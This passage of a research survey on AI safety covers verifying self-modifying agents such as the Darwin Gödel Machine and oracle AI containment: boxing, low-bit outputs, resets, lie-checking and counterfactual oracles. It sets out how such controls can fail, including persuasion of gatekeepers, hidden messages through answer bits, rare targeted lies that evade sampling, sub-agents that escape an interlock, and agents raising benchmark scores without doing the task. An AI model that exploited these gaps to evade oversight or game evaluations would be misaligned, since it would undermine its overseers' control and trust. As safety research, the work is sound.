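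The theorem rules out a procedure that gives the right answer for every program, but it allows one that approves some programs and reports that it cannot verify the rest. That is enough for a cautious team, which can refuse to run anything it has not verified. The team would reject many harmless programs, which would reduce usefulness but not safety.

Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, accept that nobody can decide whether an arbitrary AI is aligned, but argue that developers can build provably aligned AIs from a finite set of operations already proved aligned. They want alignment to come from the system's architecture, and would also require the system always to stop after a finite number of steps. Schmidhuber had made the related point about the Gödel machine that undecidability theorems concern infinitely many possible cases,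 whereas a real machine will meet a limited number of events in a limited lifetime.

Alfonseca and colleagues anticipated part of this reply. They note that engineers already verify restricted kinds of programs, such as those that schedule trains. They think such verification cannot work for a superintelligence, which would use a general-purpose programming language and take the state of the world as its input. They illustrate how hard even tiny programs are to analyse with "busy beavers", programs that write as many symbols as possible before stopping. When they wrote, researchers had still not managed to analyse about 40 programs with only five internal states.

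That example now supports the other side, because in 2024 an online collaboration called the Busy Beaver Challenge settled all the remaining five-state cases with a proof that a computer could check. No general method exists, but people found proofs for those particular programs. An AGI would be far more complicated, and nobody has shown that developers could build one from operations proven safe. They would also need an exact definition of harm. The impossibility proof avoids this need by assuming that the programming language contains a command that harms people.

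Self-modification makes verification even harder. A verified program that rewrites itself becomes a different program, so the original proof has to cover every rewrite it might make. Developers could restrict it to rewrites that use only the verified operations, but this would also limit how much it could improve. The work of Alfonseca and colleagues therefore leaves open whether a team could ever justify lifting its restriction. It also gives the team a strong reason to design the system for verification from the beginning, because the team may be unable to verify a system built without this in mind.

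### Testing in place of proof

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, replaced Schmidhuber's proofs with tests because they consider it impossible in practice to prove that most changes to an AI system are beneficial. For example, giving a coding agent another testing tool sounds useful, but a tool that suits one set-up may confuse the agent in another, so the only way to find out whether it helps is to try it.

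The Darwin Gödel Machine starts with one coding agent, which consists of a language model and a small program that lets the model run commands and edit files. The language model's weights never change. The agent improves itself by rewriting the program around the model, in a cycle that Zhang and colleagues repeated 80 times:

1. The system chooses an agent from its archive, favouring agents that have high scores and few descendants.
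2. That agent examines records of its own performance, proposes a new feature and adds it to its own code.
3. The system tests the new agent on coding problems.
4. If the new agent still runs and can still edit code, it joins the archive, even if its score has fallen.

The machine made useful changes to itself, such as viewing part of a file instead of the whole, and making several attempts at a problem and having a language model choose the best. Zhang and colleagues measured the results on SWE-bench, which tests whether agents can fix problems in existing software, and on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages. They also tried the best agents on a different test or with a different language model.

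| Test | Original agent | Best agent found |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | 20.0% | 50.0% |
| Polyglot | 14.2% | 30.7% |
| Agent developed on SWE-bench, tested on Polyglot | 14.2% | 28.9% |
| Agent developed on Polyglot, tested on SWE-bench | 20.0% | 24.5% |
| SWE-bench, using Claude 3.7 Sonnet instead of Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% |
| SWE-bench, using o3-mini instead of Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 23.0% | 33.0% |

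The machine also did better on tests it had not used during development, which suggests that some of its improvements were generally useful. Self-modification itself also mattered, since progress soon slowed when the original agent made all the changes and never improved its own ability to make them.

Zhang and colleagues ran every agent in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what a program can affect. They also limited running time and network access, and recorded every change so that people could trace and reverse it. The agents could not alter the procedure that chose which of them to modify next and maintained the archive. The researchers found no evidence of harmful or malicious behaviour, but some changes raised an agent's score without the agent doing the task the score was meant to measure. They warned that if a benchmark leaves out a property such as safety, self-modification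 could amplify the resulting faults over many generations.

These tests are good enough to decide which coding agent to keep in a sandbox, where a poor change does little harm and may even help. Two of the changes that led to the best agent lowered the SWE-bench score before later changes raised it above all earlier results. Developers might not get a second chance after a harmful change to an AGI, and if the AGI had reason to hide the change, its test results might look better than its parent's.

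The samples are also too small to support much confidence. Suppose a team examines 80 changes, finds them all harmless and has missed nothing. At the usual 95% confidence level, that result is still consistent with 3.7% of changes being harmful. At that rate, the next 19 changes would probably include a harmful one if the risks were independent. To show that the rate was below one in a million, the team would need about three million harmless changes in a row, and Yudkowsky's billion modifications would require a far lower rate.

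### Later self-modifying systems

Later work casts doubt on how well tests predict even a system's capability. The Darwin Gödel Machine assumes that an agent with a higher coding score will also be better at improving itself. Wang, Piękos and colleagues found in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, a paper for a 2026 conference, that this is not always true, so they judge an agent partly by its descendants. This may be a better way to find promising agents, but it would be an awkward safety test, because a team would have to let a system produce descendants to learn what they would be like.

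Other systems leave fewer natural points to stop and check. Live-SWE-Agent changes its own tools while working on a task, according to the survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026). In *Group-Evolving Agents* (2026), agents improve by sharing experience, which would probably make it harder to trace a fault to a single parent.

Zhang and colleagues suggested keeping one part of a self-improving system unmodifiable, so that it could evaluate the rest and halt it if necessary. By contrast, *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) describes two systems, Gödel Agent and Hyperagents, that can also edit their own self-modification procedure, and credits this approach with better performance across different kinds of task. If those gains hold up, a team that keeps the procedure fixed for safety will lose some capability relative to rivals that do not.

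## The Oracle AI proposal of 2012 and its methods of control

A team that cannot yet justify letting its system change itself might still use it only to answer questions. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom examined this option, known as an oracle AI, in detail in *Thinking inside the box* (2012). They looked for faults in each of the available methods of controlling an oracle and did not offer a finished design. Armstrong covered the same methods more briefly in *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*. He called the exercise "generally discouraging", but thought that developers of highly intelligent AI should still aim for oracles.

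### A machine built for confinement

Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom assumed an oracle that runs on hardware in one place and exchanges text with people. Its operators can return it to a saved starting state at any time. Its background knowledge is in a separate store, which it can read but not alter and which the operators can detach. The operators can therefore build a wall around the hardware, erase whatever the oracle has been planning, and choose what it knows when it answers each question. Before asking about the strength of a bridge, for example, they could remove everything about human psychology.

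Today's language models fit only part of this description. A company can start every conversation from the same saved weights, but training spreads information throughout those weights, so nobody can simply remove the information about people.

### What counts as an accurate answer

An oracle is supposed to answer accurately, but accuracy is hard to define precisely enough for a machine. Suppose a mayor asks how to end her city's traffic jams. "Remove all the cars" would work, but it is no use to her. A forecast of every vehicle's movements might be correct, but she could not read it. A useful answer has to leave most things out, and what it leaves out affects what she comes to believe, so an oracle could mislead her without saying anything false. Accuracy would have to mean something like giving the questioner a true understanding of what she wanted to know. That definition depends on human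 intentions and beliefs, which are also part of what makes Friendliness hard to specify.

An oracle's answer can change the outcome it predicts, so some questions have more than one accurate answer. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (2026) calls this "performativity" and counts it among the fundamental problems with oracles. Suppose a regulator asks whether a bank will fail this month and publishes the reply. "Yes" might cause a run that ruins the bank, while "no" might reassure its depositors and save it. Either answer would then be correct, so an instruction to be accurate would not determine which one the oracle gives. Its answer, and therefore the bank's fate, would depend on some other feature of its design.

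### Physical isolation and restricted output

The simplest method is to put the oracle in a box. Armstrong suggests a Faraday cage, a metal enclosure that blocks radio signals, inside a concrete bunker. The oracle would have no robot arms and little or no control over anything with moving parts, so it could not start manufacturing. A human gatekeeper could destroy it with explosives placed around the cage. Armstrong prefers crude barriers to sophisticated ones because a clever program might find a flaw in an advanced electronic lock, but without limbs it could not knock down a wall.

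Armstrong thought that developers should always use physical isolation and that they probably already knew how to do it well. The weakness is the text channel, because the oracle could try to persuade the people who read its answers to release it. Yudkowsky had tested this possibility in role-plays with human volunteers. Armstrong concluded that physical isolation alone would not make a superintelligent AI safe, but he saw value in leaving it only one way to escape.

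Operators can narrow the text channel by restricting the oracle to "yes", "no" and "undetermined". One bit is the information in a choice between two equally likely options, and a choice between three carries at most log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. Twenty answers carry at most about 32 bits, the size of four characters in ordinary computer text, so an oracle would need to answer many questions to send a long hidden message.

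The limit rises quickly as answers become more informative. A probability given to three digits has about 1,000 possible values, so it can carry up to 10 bits, and twenty such answers could carry 200. Armstrong points out that more detailed answers may be worth the risk if they save the operators from asking follow-up questions.

He regards restricted output as very useful against persuasion but notes that an oracle could still influence people through the content of its answers. Limiting the number of bits in an answer does not limit its consequences. If a government asks whether a neighbouring country is about to attack, a false "yes" is only one bit but could start a war. The restriction is therefore most useful when the operators can check an answer some other way before they act on it.

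### Resets, virtual worlds and limits on information

Operators can also reset the oracle to its starting state after every answer. Armstrong ranks this above virtual worlds and limits on input because an oracle that cannot build on earlier conversations cannot carry out some kinds of long-term plan. However, the people who read its earlier answers still remember them, so those answers can continue to have effects after the reset.

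A reset also helps limit self-improvement. If the oracle rewrites part of its own code while working on a question, returning it to the saved state undoes the change, so improvements cannot build up from one question to the next. It could still improve itself while working on a single long question. Operators would also be tempted to save the improved version if it gave better answers, and later resets would then restore that version instead of the original.

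The next method is to run the oracle in a virtual world, or in several layers of virtual machines, so that it cannot easily tell which layer is real. Armstrong thinks this could be useful for an oracle that answers highly technical questions. A question about pure geometry need not contain any facts about the people asking it, whereas the oracle would learn from a question about tax law that it was dealing with a society that had taxes, courts and money.

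In 2010, the philosopher David Chalmers considered a more ambitious version, which he called the "leakproof singularity". Researchers would create AI in a simulated world that nothing could leave, even let it design better AI there, and watch to see whether the results were benign. He concluded that a completely leakproof world was impossible, or at least pointless, because researchers cannot learn anything from a simulation without letting information out. To have any hope of containing such a system, they would also have to keep information about themselves from getting in. Chalmers still thought virtual worlds were worth using with early systems, which might stay confined long enough for people to study them.

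Chalmers's proposal would also let researchers control self-improvement. If the simulated world has its own simple physics and the AI's program runs outside it, the AI cannot inspect or alter that program by examining its simulated body. He also suggested giving early systems a strong aversion to creating successors, so that people could study each generation before allowing the next. His plan combines confinement with something like Yudkowsky's controlled ascent, but researchers would still have to judge whether good behaviour in a simulation would continue outside it.

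Armstrong's least favoured method of this kind is to limit the information the oracle receives. A very capable system might infer a lot from how a question is worded, and its operators could not tell how much they had revealed. He makes an exception for some closed situations, in which people can specify everything the system is told.

### Rules and training

All these methods are meant to contain an oracle regardless of its goals. Armstrong expected the largest gains to come from shaping those goals, and the most obvious way to do that is to write rules. He thought rules could be the most secure method if someone defined their terms clearly, but even "stay in the box" is hard to define.

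A programmer first has to specify what must stay in the box. This presumably includes exact copies of the oracle, slightly altered copies, and any set of separate programs that together behave as the oracle would. Defining "staying in" is harder still, because the rule must allow waste heat to leave the box but forbid a laser beam. The oracle might also discover a new theory of physics in which "electrons" do not exist, and decide that a rule about electrons no longer restricts it.

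Time causes similar trouble. Armstrong imagines an oracle with the premise that it is no crime to kill someone painlessly, for the sake of some other good, if that person would die within a microsecond anyway. An oracle that could redefine its units of time might apply this almost harmless-sounding premise to someone with decades left to live. Armstrong considered the difficulty of soundly defining space and time the main obstacle to writing rules, and he hoped a few good ideas might be enough to overcome it.

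Training by feedback avoids the need for exact definitions. People reward the system when it behaves as they want, and it may learn the concept behind the rewards even if nobody could define that concept. Armstrong suggests that an oracle could learn about time from the ticking of a clock. What it learned might also hold up better than a written rule under a new theory of physics, because it would not depend on one exact definition.

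Because the trained oracle is opaque, behaviour that looks right during training may change when it starts its real work. Training by feedback also rewards the oracle for influencing the people who give the feedback, which is a serious fault because persuasion is its most dangerous ability. If those people prefer confident answers, for instance, it will learn to sound confident whether or not it is right.

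### Impatience and indifference

If an oracle has an explicit utility function, its designers can change that function to make harmful plans less attractive. One way is to apply a high discount rate, which makes the oracle value future results much less than immediate ones. With a discount factor of γ per minute, a result *t* minutes away is worth γᵗ times as much as an immediate one. If γ = ½, a result a day away is worth 1/2¹⁴⁴⁰ as much, or about one part in 10⁴³³. An oracle with that rate would have almost no reason to begin a plan that took a month.

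Armstrong proposes this as an extra precaution. It would not prevent a harmful plan that brings rewards quickly, and a machine that thinks a thousand times faster than a person can do more than 16 hours' worth of human thinking in a minute. The precaution also depends on a reliable definition of time, since an oracle that could change how it counted minutes could make distant rewards valuable again.

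Armstrong's other proposal is to make the oracle indifferent to a particular event. He suggests this both for the detonation of the explosives around the oracle and for the effect of its answers on people. To make it indifferent to whether anyone reads an answer, the designers can add a correction to its utility whenever someone does. For an answer *a*, the correction is

*c*(*a*) = E[*U* | *a*, unread] − E[*U* | *a*, read]

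where *U* is the oracle's original utility and E is its expected value. Suppose an honest answer is worth 5 to the oracle if nobody reads it and 6 if somebody does. A manipulative answer is worth only 4 if nobody reads it, but 100 if somebody does, because the reader will then give the oracle more computers. Without a correction, the oracle prefers to manipulate. The corrections are −1 for the honest answer and −96 for the manipulative one, so the two answers are worth 5 and 4 whether or not anyone reads them, and the oracle prefers to be honest.

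The example works because the honest answer is worth more when nobody reads it. Indifference removes the reward for influencing readers, but the designers still have to give the oracle a reason to be accurate, which later formal designs try to provide. They also have to identify every event that matters. An oracle indifferent to its explosives would have no reason to disarm or maintain them. The method also requires a utility function that designers can find and edit, which feedback training does not provide.

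### Checking the answers

The remaining methods are meant to catch a dishonest oracle. One is to check a random sample of its answers thoroughly. Armstrong insists that people choose the sample after the oracle has answered, because an oracle that could recognise a test question might answer it honestly and lie elsewhere.

If people check 1,000 randomly chosen answers and find no errors, they can conclude with 95% confidence that the oracle's error rate is below about 0.3%. Armstrong considers this a fairly good estimate of how far to trust the oracle, and it doesn't get weaker as the total number of answers grows. But an error rate of 0.3% would still allow 30 false answers in 10,000.

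That rate might be acceptable for an unreliable machine, but a dishonest machine could choose where to put its errors. If it lied once in 10,000 answers, on the question where lying would help it most, a random check of 1,000 answers would have only a 10% chance of finding the lie. People would have to check 9,500 answers to raise that chance to 95%, and the oracle would then save them very little work. A random check therefore provides much better evidence about ordinary mistakes than about rare lies.

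The sample is also limited to answers that people can check. Armstrong describes the method for an oracle that is asked only questions people could eventually answer themselves. Such an oracle would save time, but it could not safely tell people things they had no way of working out. If it also answered harder questions, its record on the easier ones would be poor evidence of its honesty on the rest.

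Another method is to put the same question to several oracles that cannot communicate. A lie will go unnoticed only if they all tell the same one. Armstrong thinks this could force them to be truthful if they have different goals and none knows the others' goals. If developers built them all in much the same way, they might have the same reason to tell the same lie.

Comparing the answers of separate oracles works less well when the operators also restrict the output. If the only permitted answers are "yes", "no" and "undetermined", and the true answer is "yes", two oracles that each chose a false answer at random would match half the time. If they had to give a three-digit number, they would match only about once in a thousand. Operators who use both methods therefore face a tradeoff, because shortening the answers to limit hidden messages also makes disagreement less likely to expose a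 false answer.

Armstrong is less impressed by traps, such as extra computing power that the oracle has been told not to use. A trap may expose bad goals while a system is immature, but he thinks it would be almost useless against a superintelligence, which would recognise it.

### Which questions to ask

These methods work best on a fairly narrow range of questions. Technical questions tell the Oracle less about the outside world, and if people could eventually solve a question themselves, they can check the answers at random. Questions about politics or how to influence people are much riskier, because a wrong answer could do great harm and might be very hard to recognise. Even a correct answer can be dangerous if the wrong person receives it. A commenter on one of Yudkowsky's essays imagined someone asking how to take over the world and receiving a plan that works.

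*Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* gives another example, in which advice that would help a defender might also enable the defender to sabotage the attacker. Even if a machine is limited to answering questions, somebody has to decide which answers people should have. An oracle that tried to decide whom to help would need some grasp of human values. If it answered everyone, its owners would have to decide by controlling who could use it.

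Developers could limit the oracle to one subject so that it cannot answer the most dangerous questions. Sarma and Hay (2017), in *Robust Computer Algebra, Theorem Proving, and Oracle AI*, call such a machine a domain-specific oracle. Their example is a computer algebra system, which solves equations and performs other standard mathematical calculations. They thought such systems were better suited to safety research than the general question-answering systems of the time, whose designs varied too much for rigorous analysis.

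Sarma and Hay recommend combining computer algebra systems with theorem provers, which check every step of a proof against a set of axioms. People would then have to trust only the much simpler program that checked the proof, not the oracle that found the answer. This is a stronger safeguard than random testing because it covers every answer, including ones no person could have found. But it can't be used for every question, since nobody can write a formal proof that an economic policy will make people happier.

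Narrow oracles are also less safe inside a larger system. Sarma and Hay warn that a mostly harmless flaw in a calculator could become dangerous if a more general AI exploited it to give people hard-to-verify answers. For example, the general AI might deliberately use a faulty algebra program to confirm a wrong calculation. Strengthening the algebra program would prevent that deception but would not make the general AI more honest.

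### Drexler's empty learners

Drexler (2015), in *MDL Intelligence Distillation*, proposes a way to obtain narrow systems even after AI has become capable of rapid self-improvement. He assumes that people cannot read such an AI's contents, that nobody has made superintelligent agents safe, and that people will use the technology regardless. Under his plan, developers use the AI's power of improvement to find the smallest program that can still learn equally well, rather than to build a more intelligent AI. "MDL" stands for "minimum description length", a measure of how briefly something can be described.

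The smallest program that can learn does not need to know much. Human infants can learn any language without already knowing its words, and no machine, however intelligent, could guess whether its users spoke English or Chinese. Vocabulary takes up space and is easy to teach later, so the search for a smaller program would remove it. Drexler argues that the search would also remove plans for acting in the world, because a detailed plan must contain facts about the world that a learner does not need.

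Developers would then copy this nearly empty learner and teach each copy a single subject, recording everything they taught it. They could remove a specialist's ability to learn once it was competent, and return it to the same saved state before each task. Several specialists could work together on problems too broad for one. In Drexler's engineering example, one program discusses the requirements with the user in words and sketches, and another turns them into a physical specification. Other programs, which have no knowledge of human language, generate and test designs.

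Drexler's proposal depends heavily on limiting information, a method that Armstrong ranked below resets and virtual worlds. But their views overlap. Armstrong made an exception for closed situations, which include Drexler's clearest examples, such as proving theorems. Drexler also admits that it may be extremely hard to judge how much a system could infer from informal knowledge of the world. Both approaches would face this problem with an oracle that advised on economics or medicine.

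Drexler acknowledges that safe specialists could add up to a dangerous system, and that no sharp boundary separates designing a circuit from planning a strategy. A more immediate problem is that the learner has to be produced by the original AI, whose contents nobody understands. Drexler assumes that AI becomes able to improve itself before it becomes a dangerous agent, or that developers can return to an earlier saved version and redo the work more carefully. If a dangerous AI did the work, it might hide something in the parts the learner needs. Drexler thinks a fresh, compact replacement would remove whatever was hidden, even if nobody understood it, but he also expects to use a superintelligent system to make the replacement.

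### Why answering questions may require goals

Yudkowsky had argued against the basic idea of an oracle four years before the joint paper appeared. In *Dreams of Friendliness* (2008), he considered the common suggestion that an AI that only answers questions would need no goals and therefore no Friendliness. He replied that selecting correct answers is already pursuing a goal, and that the same is true of planning how to acquire knowledge and choosing efficient ways to solve a problem. He also assumed that such an AI would have to improve its own code to become a superintelligence.

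Yudkowsky suggested that people overlook this because they judge by their own experience. Someone who is asked the time and says "7:30" is not aware of pursuing a goal. But the answer depends on a brain shaped by evolution and on a watch that the person chose to buy and knows how to read. An AI's designers have to supply the equivalent of these. Yudkowsky feared that a powerful process directed at answering questions might find strange ways to succeed, such as filling the universe with tiny users who ask easy questions.

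Another suggestion was to forbid the oracle to affect the world except through its answers, with an infinite penalty for disobedience. Yudkowsky pointed out that any computer affects its surroundings. A hard drive's moving parts exert a tiny gravitational pull on nearby objects, and small disturbances can grow into large ones. Every option, including doing nothing, would therefore incur the infinite penalty, and the oracle would have no basis for choosing between them. Yudkowsky called this a silly version of the idea, but said he had heard people propose it. A finite penalty for important effects would avoid this problem, but someone would have to define which effects are important, and that definition depends on what people value.

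He argued that building a machine that answered questions "the way the programmers meant them" would be a substantial problem in Friendliness, though he did not claim that oracles were impossible. If an oracle could correctly answer a request for the code of an AI that always does the right thing, its makers would already have had to solve the whole problem. In the comments, he said that he reconsidered the idea every year or so because Bostrom thought it might be important. He preferred the name "Friendly Oracle AI" because he thought an oracle would not let researchers skip any of the theoretical work.

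Yudkowsky's objection shows that an oracle needs a powerful search for answers, but not that the search must include actions in the outside world. A theorem prover that searches only possible proofs, like the program that searches only chess moves, will never find the option of seizing more computers. The risk is greater for an oracle that can answer questions about anything, because it may have to model people, computers and itself, and to plan how to use its time and memory. The objection is therefore weaker against the narrow oracles of Sarma and Hay than against the general one that Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom had in mind.

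### Why the 2012 authors still preferred oracles

Armstrong used Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest complete description of something, to support his claim that a safe oracle is easier to specify than a safe agent. He thought a description of staying in a box and answering accurately would be many orders of magnitude shorter than a description of the values of the AI's makers.

That comparison is weaker than it looks, because "accurately" and "staying in the box" also need long definitions. Armstrong himself wrote, in discussing utility functions, that the Friendliness problem for an oracle was "not much simpler". His broader claim could still be true, since even a long definition of accuracy might omit most of human morality. But nobody had written either description, so he could not compare their lengths.

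His other reason is that people can use more methods of control on a confined machine than on one that is free to act, however simple or complex the oracle's goals are. They can reset it, restrict its answers, compare it with other oracles and keep it away from factories. If its goals turn out to be bad, it will have fewer ways to pursue them. Yudkowsky was asking whether an oracle would let researchers avoid the work on Friendliness, while Armstrong was asking whether it would be safer than the same system without a box. A developer could agree with Yudkowsky that the work is unavoidable and still want the box in case the work contains a mistake.

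The advantage depends on people still treating the oracle as dangerous. They might ask it riskier questions because they believe the box makes it safe, or approve its advice too quickly to review it properly. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom were more cautious in their joint paper than Armstrong was alone. They concluded that an oracle "might be safer than unrestricted AI" but would remain potentially dangerous, and they warned that competition could lead developers to neglect precautions.

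A commenter on *Dreams of Friendliness* had raised a related objection. An AI that only gives advice is slow because people have to carry the advice out, so a rival's robots might overrun its owners. Another commenter replied that if researchers can cooperate on Friendliness, they can also agree to build only oracles. That agreement would be harder to keep, because a rival could turn an oracle into an agent by connecting its answers to machines that carry them out.

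## Oracles designed to gain nothing from manipulating people

Armstrong's indifference correction was meant to remove an oracle's reward for influencing its readers, but not to make the oracle accurate. Later designs are meant to do both by controlling which answers earn a reward and when the reward arrives.

### Forecasts that change what they forecast

A developer can reward an oracle for accurate forecasts by using a proper scoring rule, under which a forecaster gets the best expected score by stating the probability it actually believes. A common example is squared error. If the oracle gives an event the probability *p*, its penalty is (1 − *p*)² if the event happens and *p*² if it doesn't. But the rule guarantees honesty only when the forecast has no effect on the event.

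Take the earlier example of a bank whose nervous depositors react to a forecast. Suppose the chance of a run is 5% if the oracle publishes nothing, and 0.05 + 0.9*p* if it publishes a probability *p*. The expected squared error is then

(0.05 + 0.9*p*)(1 − *p*)² + (0.95 − 0.9*p*)*p*² = 0.05 + 0.8*p* − 0.8*p*²

| Published forecast | Resulting chance of a run | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|
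| 0% | 5% | 0.05 |
| 5% | 9.5% | 0.088 |
| 50% | 50% | 0.25 |
| 100% | 95% | 0.05 |

The oracle's error is lowest when it announces either that a run is certain or that there will be no run. The two announcements score equally well, but the first causes a run. If depositors were slightly more nervous, so that announcing a certain run raised the chance of one to 96%, the oracle would score better by ruining the bank, even if it had no grudge against the bank and no plan to escape.

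The only forecast that comes true as stated is 50%, and it has the worst expected score because an even chance is the hardest to predict. An oracle optimizing for a good score therefore has an incentive to make the world more predictable. Hudson (2024), in *Joint Scoring Rules*, mentions the extreme case that a dead person is much more predictable than a living one.

### Rewarding only the answers that nobody reads

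In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) look for oracle designs that would be safe and useful even under deliberately pessimistic assumptions. They assume that the oracle is arbitrarily intelligent and that at least one message it could send would lead people to release it. Being released would bring the oracle the highest possible reward, so an ordinary oracle would send that message.

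Their first design, the counterfactual oracle, relies on a random "erasure event":

1. The oracle writes its answer.
2. With some small probability, a random process erases the answer.
3. If the answer survives, the oracle shuts down with a reward of zero, and only then do people read what it wrote.
4. If the process erases the answer, nobody ever reads it. An automatic system keeps a record, waits to see what happens in the world, and rewards the oracle for accuracy.

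The oracle's reward is *R* = *I* × *S*(*F*, *o*), where *o* is its answer, *F* is what actually happens and *S* is a proper scoring rule. *I* is 1 if the answer is erased before anyone reads it and 0 otherwise. The oracle gains nothing by manipulating readers, because its reward is always zero when someone reads the answer. It does best by giving the answer that would be most accurate if nobody saw it.

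In the bank example, an erased forecast can't frighten depositors, so the chance of a run stays at 5% whatever the oracle writes. Its expected squared error is 0.05(1 − *p*)² + 0.95*p*², which is lowest at *p* = 0.05, so the oracle reports 5%. Announcing that a run is certain would now give it an expected error of 0.95.

The design allows answers of any length and lets operators ask the oracle several questions at once. But the oracle must try to maximize only its reward for the current episode, which is one round of questions that ends when the oracle shuts down. If it also tried to maximize rewards in later episodes, it could use an answer that people read now to get easier questions later. The oracle must also be unable to influence the automatic scorer.

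### The price of erasure

A counterfactual oracle describes a world in which nobody read its answer, so the answer can be wrong once people read it. Once depositors have read its forecast of a 5% chance of a bank run, the real chance is 9.5%, almost twice as high. Armstrong and O'Rourke found the same gap when they trained a simple neural network to forecast the profits of 26 imaginary companies. If nobody saw the forecast, each company earned a fixed amount. If the forecast was public, the company earned 70% of that amount plus 60% of whatever the network had predicted, so a company that would have made 6 made 7.8 after a forecast of 6. The network's error fell to zero on forecasts nobody saw, but not on public ones, however long it trained.

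The gap between an oracle's forecast and what happens after people read it can be an advantage when the forecast is a warning. Suppose engineers ask when a dam will fail, and the oracle answers "March". If they repair the dam in February, the answer turns out to be wrong, so an oracle that lost reward for wrong answers would have a reason not to warn them. A counterfactual oracle would lose no reward. The gap matters more to someone who needs to know what will happen after the forecast is published, such as a central banker deciding how much cash to have ready.

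The oracle also learns only from episodes in which its answer is erased. If the process erases one answer in 1,000, the oracle gets feedback once every 1,000 episodes. Erasing answers more often would teach it faster, but its owners would lose more of the answers they wanted.

Those lost answers create a harder problem, because erasure has to be credible on important questions, which people will least want to leave unanswered. A regulator who suspects that a large bank is about to fail may be tempted to recover the erased forecast from the scoring system. If the oracle expects this, it again has an incentive to influence its readers. If it thinks there is one chance in 20 that somebody will read an erased forecast, its best report in the bank example falls from 5% to about 3%. At one chance in nine, it falls to zero. The distortion is small in this case, but it comes from the incentive that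 erasure is supposed to remove.

Armstrong and O'Rourke warn that after an erasure, operators must not put the same question to a second oracle. The first oracle may anticipate this, and would then forecast a world in which people read the second oracle's answer. If the second oracle would report 5% and depositors would respond, the first does best to report 9.5%. With a long enough chain of replacements, the first answer would approach 50%.

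The scorer must also be able to find out the truth without anyone having read the answer. If the question is whether a medical treatment works, doctors must be prepared to test the treatment after the answer is erased. If the treatment is risky, they would be giving it to patients while refusing to look at the best available forecast of whether it would harm them. A hospital might reasonably decline, and the oracle's answers to such questions would then mean very little.

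### Erasure in an imagined world

*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (Holtman, 2021) describes a design that removes the need to destroy real answers. The system learns a model of the real world, then builds a second, altered model for planning. It works out the best action in the altered world and performs that action in the real one. In an oracle's altered model, people always see a blank screen. The oracle finds the answer that would best predict the future of that world and displays it to real people.

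In the bank example, the oracle would again report 5%. The regulator would get a forecast every time, and nobody would have to promise to leave an important answer unread.

This creates a problem for the learning system, which has to predict how people behave after seeing a blank screen but has never observed it. Holtman suggests using occasions when people received an answer to some unrelated question. A wheat harvest forecast, for example, would give depositors no information about the bank, so a day when the oracle made one could stand in for a day of silence. This works if depositors ignore the harvest, but less well if people have come to rely on the oracle, because they might take its silence about the bank as a bad sign.

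The real erasures in the 2017 design also regularly tested whether the oracle was right about what would happen if nobody read its answer. Holtman's version gives up that test. It also requires designers to specify which model the planner uses, which is easier in a program with separate learning and planning parts than in a single neural network trained end to end.

Holtman applies the same method to agents, including one with an interlock meant to stop it before an intelligence explosion. The interlock shuts the agent down if its projected power in the planning world exceeds a fixed limit. The projection includes any more capable sub-agent that the agent might build, so the interlock can act before the sub-agent is finished. But if the two together pass the limit only after the sub-agent has started running, the interlock stops the original agent and leaves the sub-agent running. The sub-agent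 probably has no interlock, since adding one would not have helped the original agent achieve its goal. Holtman regards the general problem of stopping sub-agents as unsolved.

### Choosing from a list of safe answers

Armstrong and O'Rourke's second design, the low-bandwidth oracle, builds on the restricted output of the 2012 proposal. The oracle chooses from a fixed list of answers that its designers know or strongly believe to be safe. People read every answer and reward the oracle after they see its effects. The oracle may still prefer to send the message that would get it released, but that message isn't on the list.

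Because people read the answers, they can ask questions that no automatic system could score. Suppose a charity wants to know which of 50 research projects is most promising. It can fund the oracle's pick and another project chosen at random, then reward the oracle according to how much better the oracle's pick turned out. The charity's judgement of "better" can be entirely subjective.

Several short answers can add up to a long one. If designers trust any message of up to 5 bits, which allows 32 possibilities, they might split a question with 1,024 possible answers between two oracles, asking each for half of the answer. If they can't score the first half until they have the second, each oracle could supply half of a dangerous message, and both would be rewarded if it worked. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore require the operators to finish scoring one oracle before they start the next. For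 the same reason, a single oracle must not be designed to maximize its total reward over several questions.

Even one oracle giving one answer can go wrong if the answer makes itself true. If the list contains only "run" and "no run", the oracle is in effect choosing between forecasts of 100% and 0%, the two that score best in the bank example. Armstrong and O'Rourke accept this limit and recommend questions whose best answer would be the same if the oracle said nothing. But to apply their test, the regulator has to know roughly how depositors would react, and may be consulting the oracle partly because nobody knows this.

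### Scoring forecasts that people read

Developers would need erasure less if a scoring rule could keep an oracle honest about events it affects. In *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) call a forecast honest if it matches what the forecaster believes will happen once the forecast is published. In the bank example, only a forecast of 50% is honest. They prove that every strictly proper scoring rule will sometimes give its best score to a forecast that isn't honest, even when exactly one honest forecast exists. Under fairly mild assumptions, the best-scoring forecast is almost never honest.

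For questions with two possible outcomes, Oesterheld and colleagues found rules that bring the best-scoring forecast as close to honesty as a designer likes, provided there is a known limit on how strongly forecasts affect events. These rules are impractical because the penalty for a small error varies enormously with the probability. An oracle might lose far more for a small error near two-thirds than for the same error near one-half, so it would learn to be careful near two-thirds and careless near one-half. They show that any rule of this kind has the same fault, and that no rule can achieve the same precision with three or more outcomes. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, reports a simple class of rules that removes the reward for manipulation in a model of two-outcome forecasts that also includes audits.

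Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, take a different route. If *q* is the chance of the event after publication, the expected squared error has two parts:

(*q* − *p*)² + *q*(1 − *q*)

The first part measures how far the forecast is from the event's true probability, *q*, and the second measures how unpredictable the event is. When the oracle announces a certain run, *q* is 0.95, so the first part is 0.0025 and the second is 0.0475. At the honest forecast of 50%, the parts are 0 and 0.25. The oracle has an incentive to manipulate depositors because manipulation shrinks the second part. Boeken and colleagues propose scoring only the first part, which makes 50% the best report.

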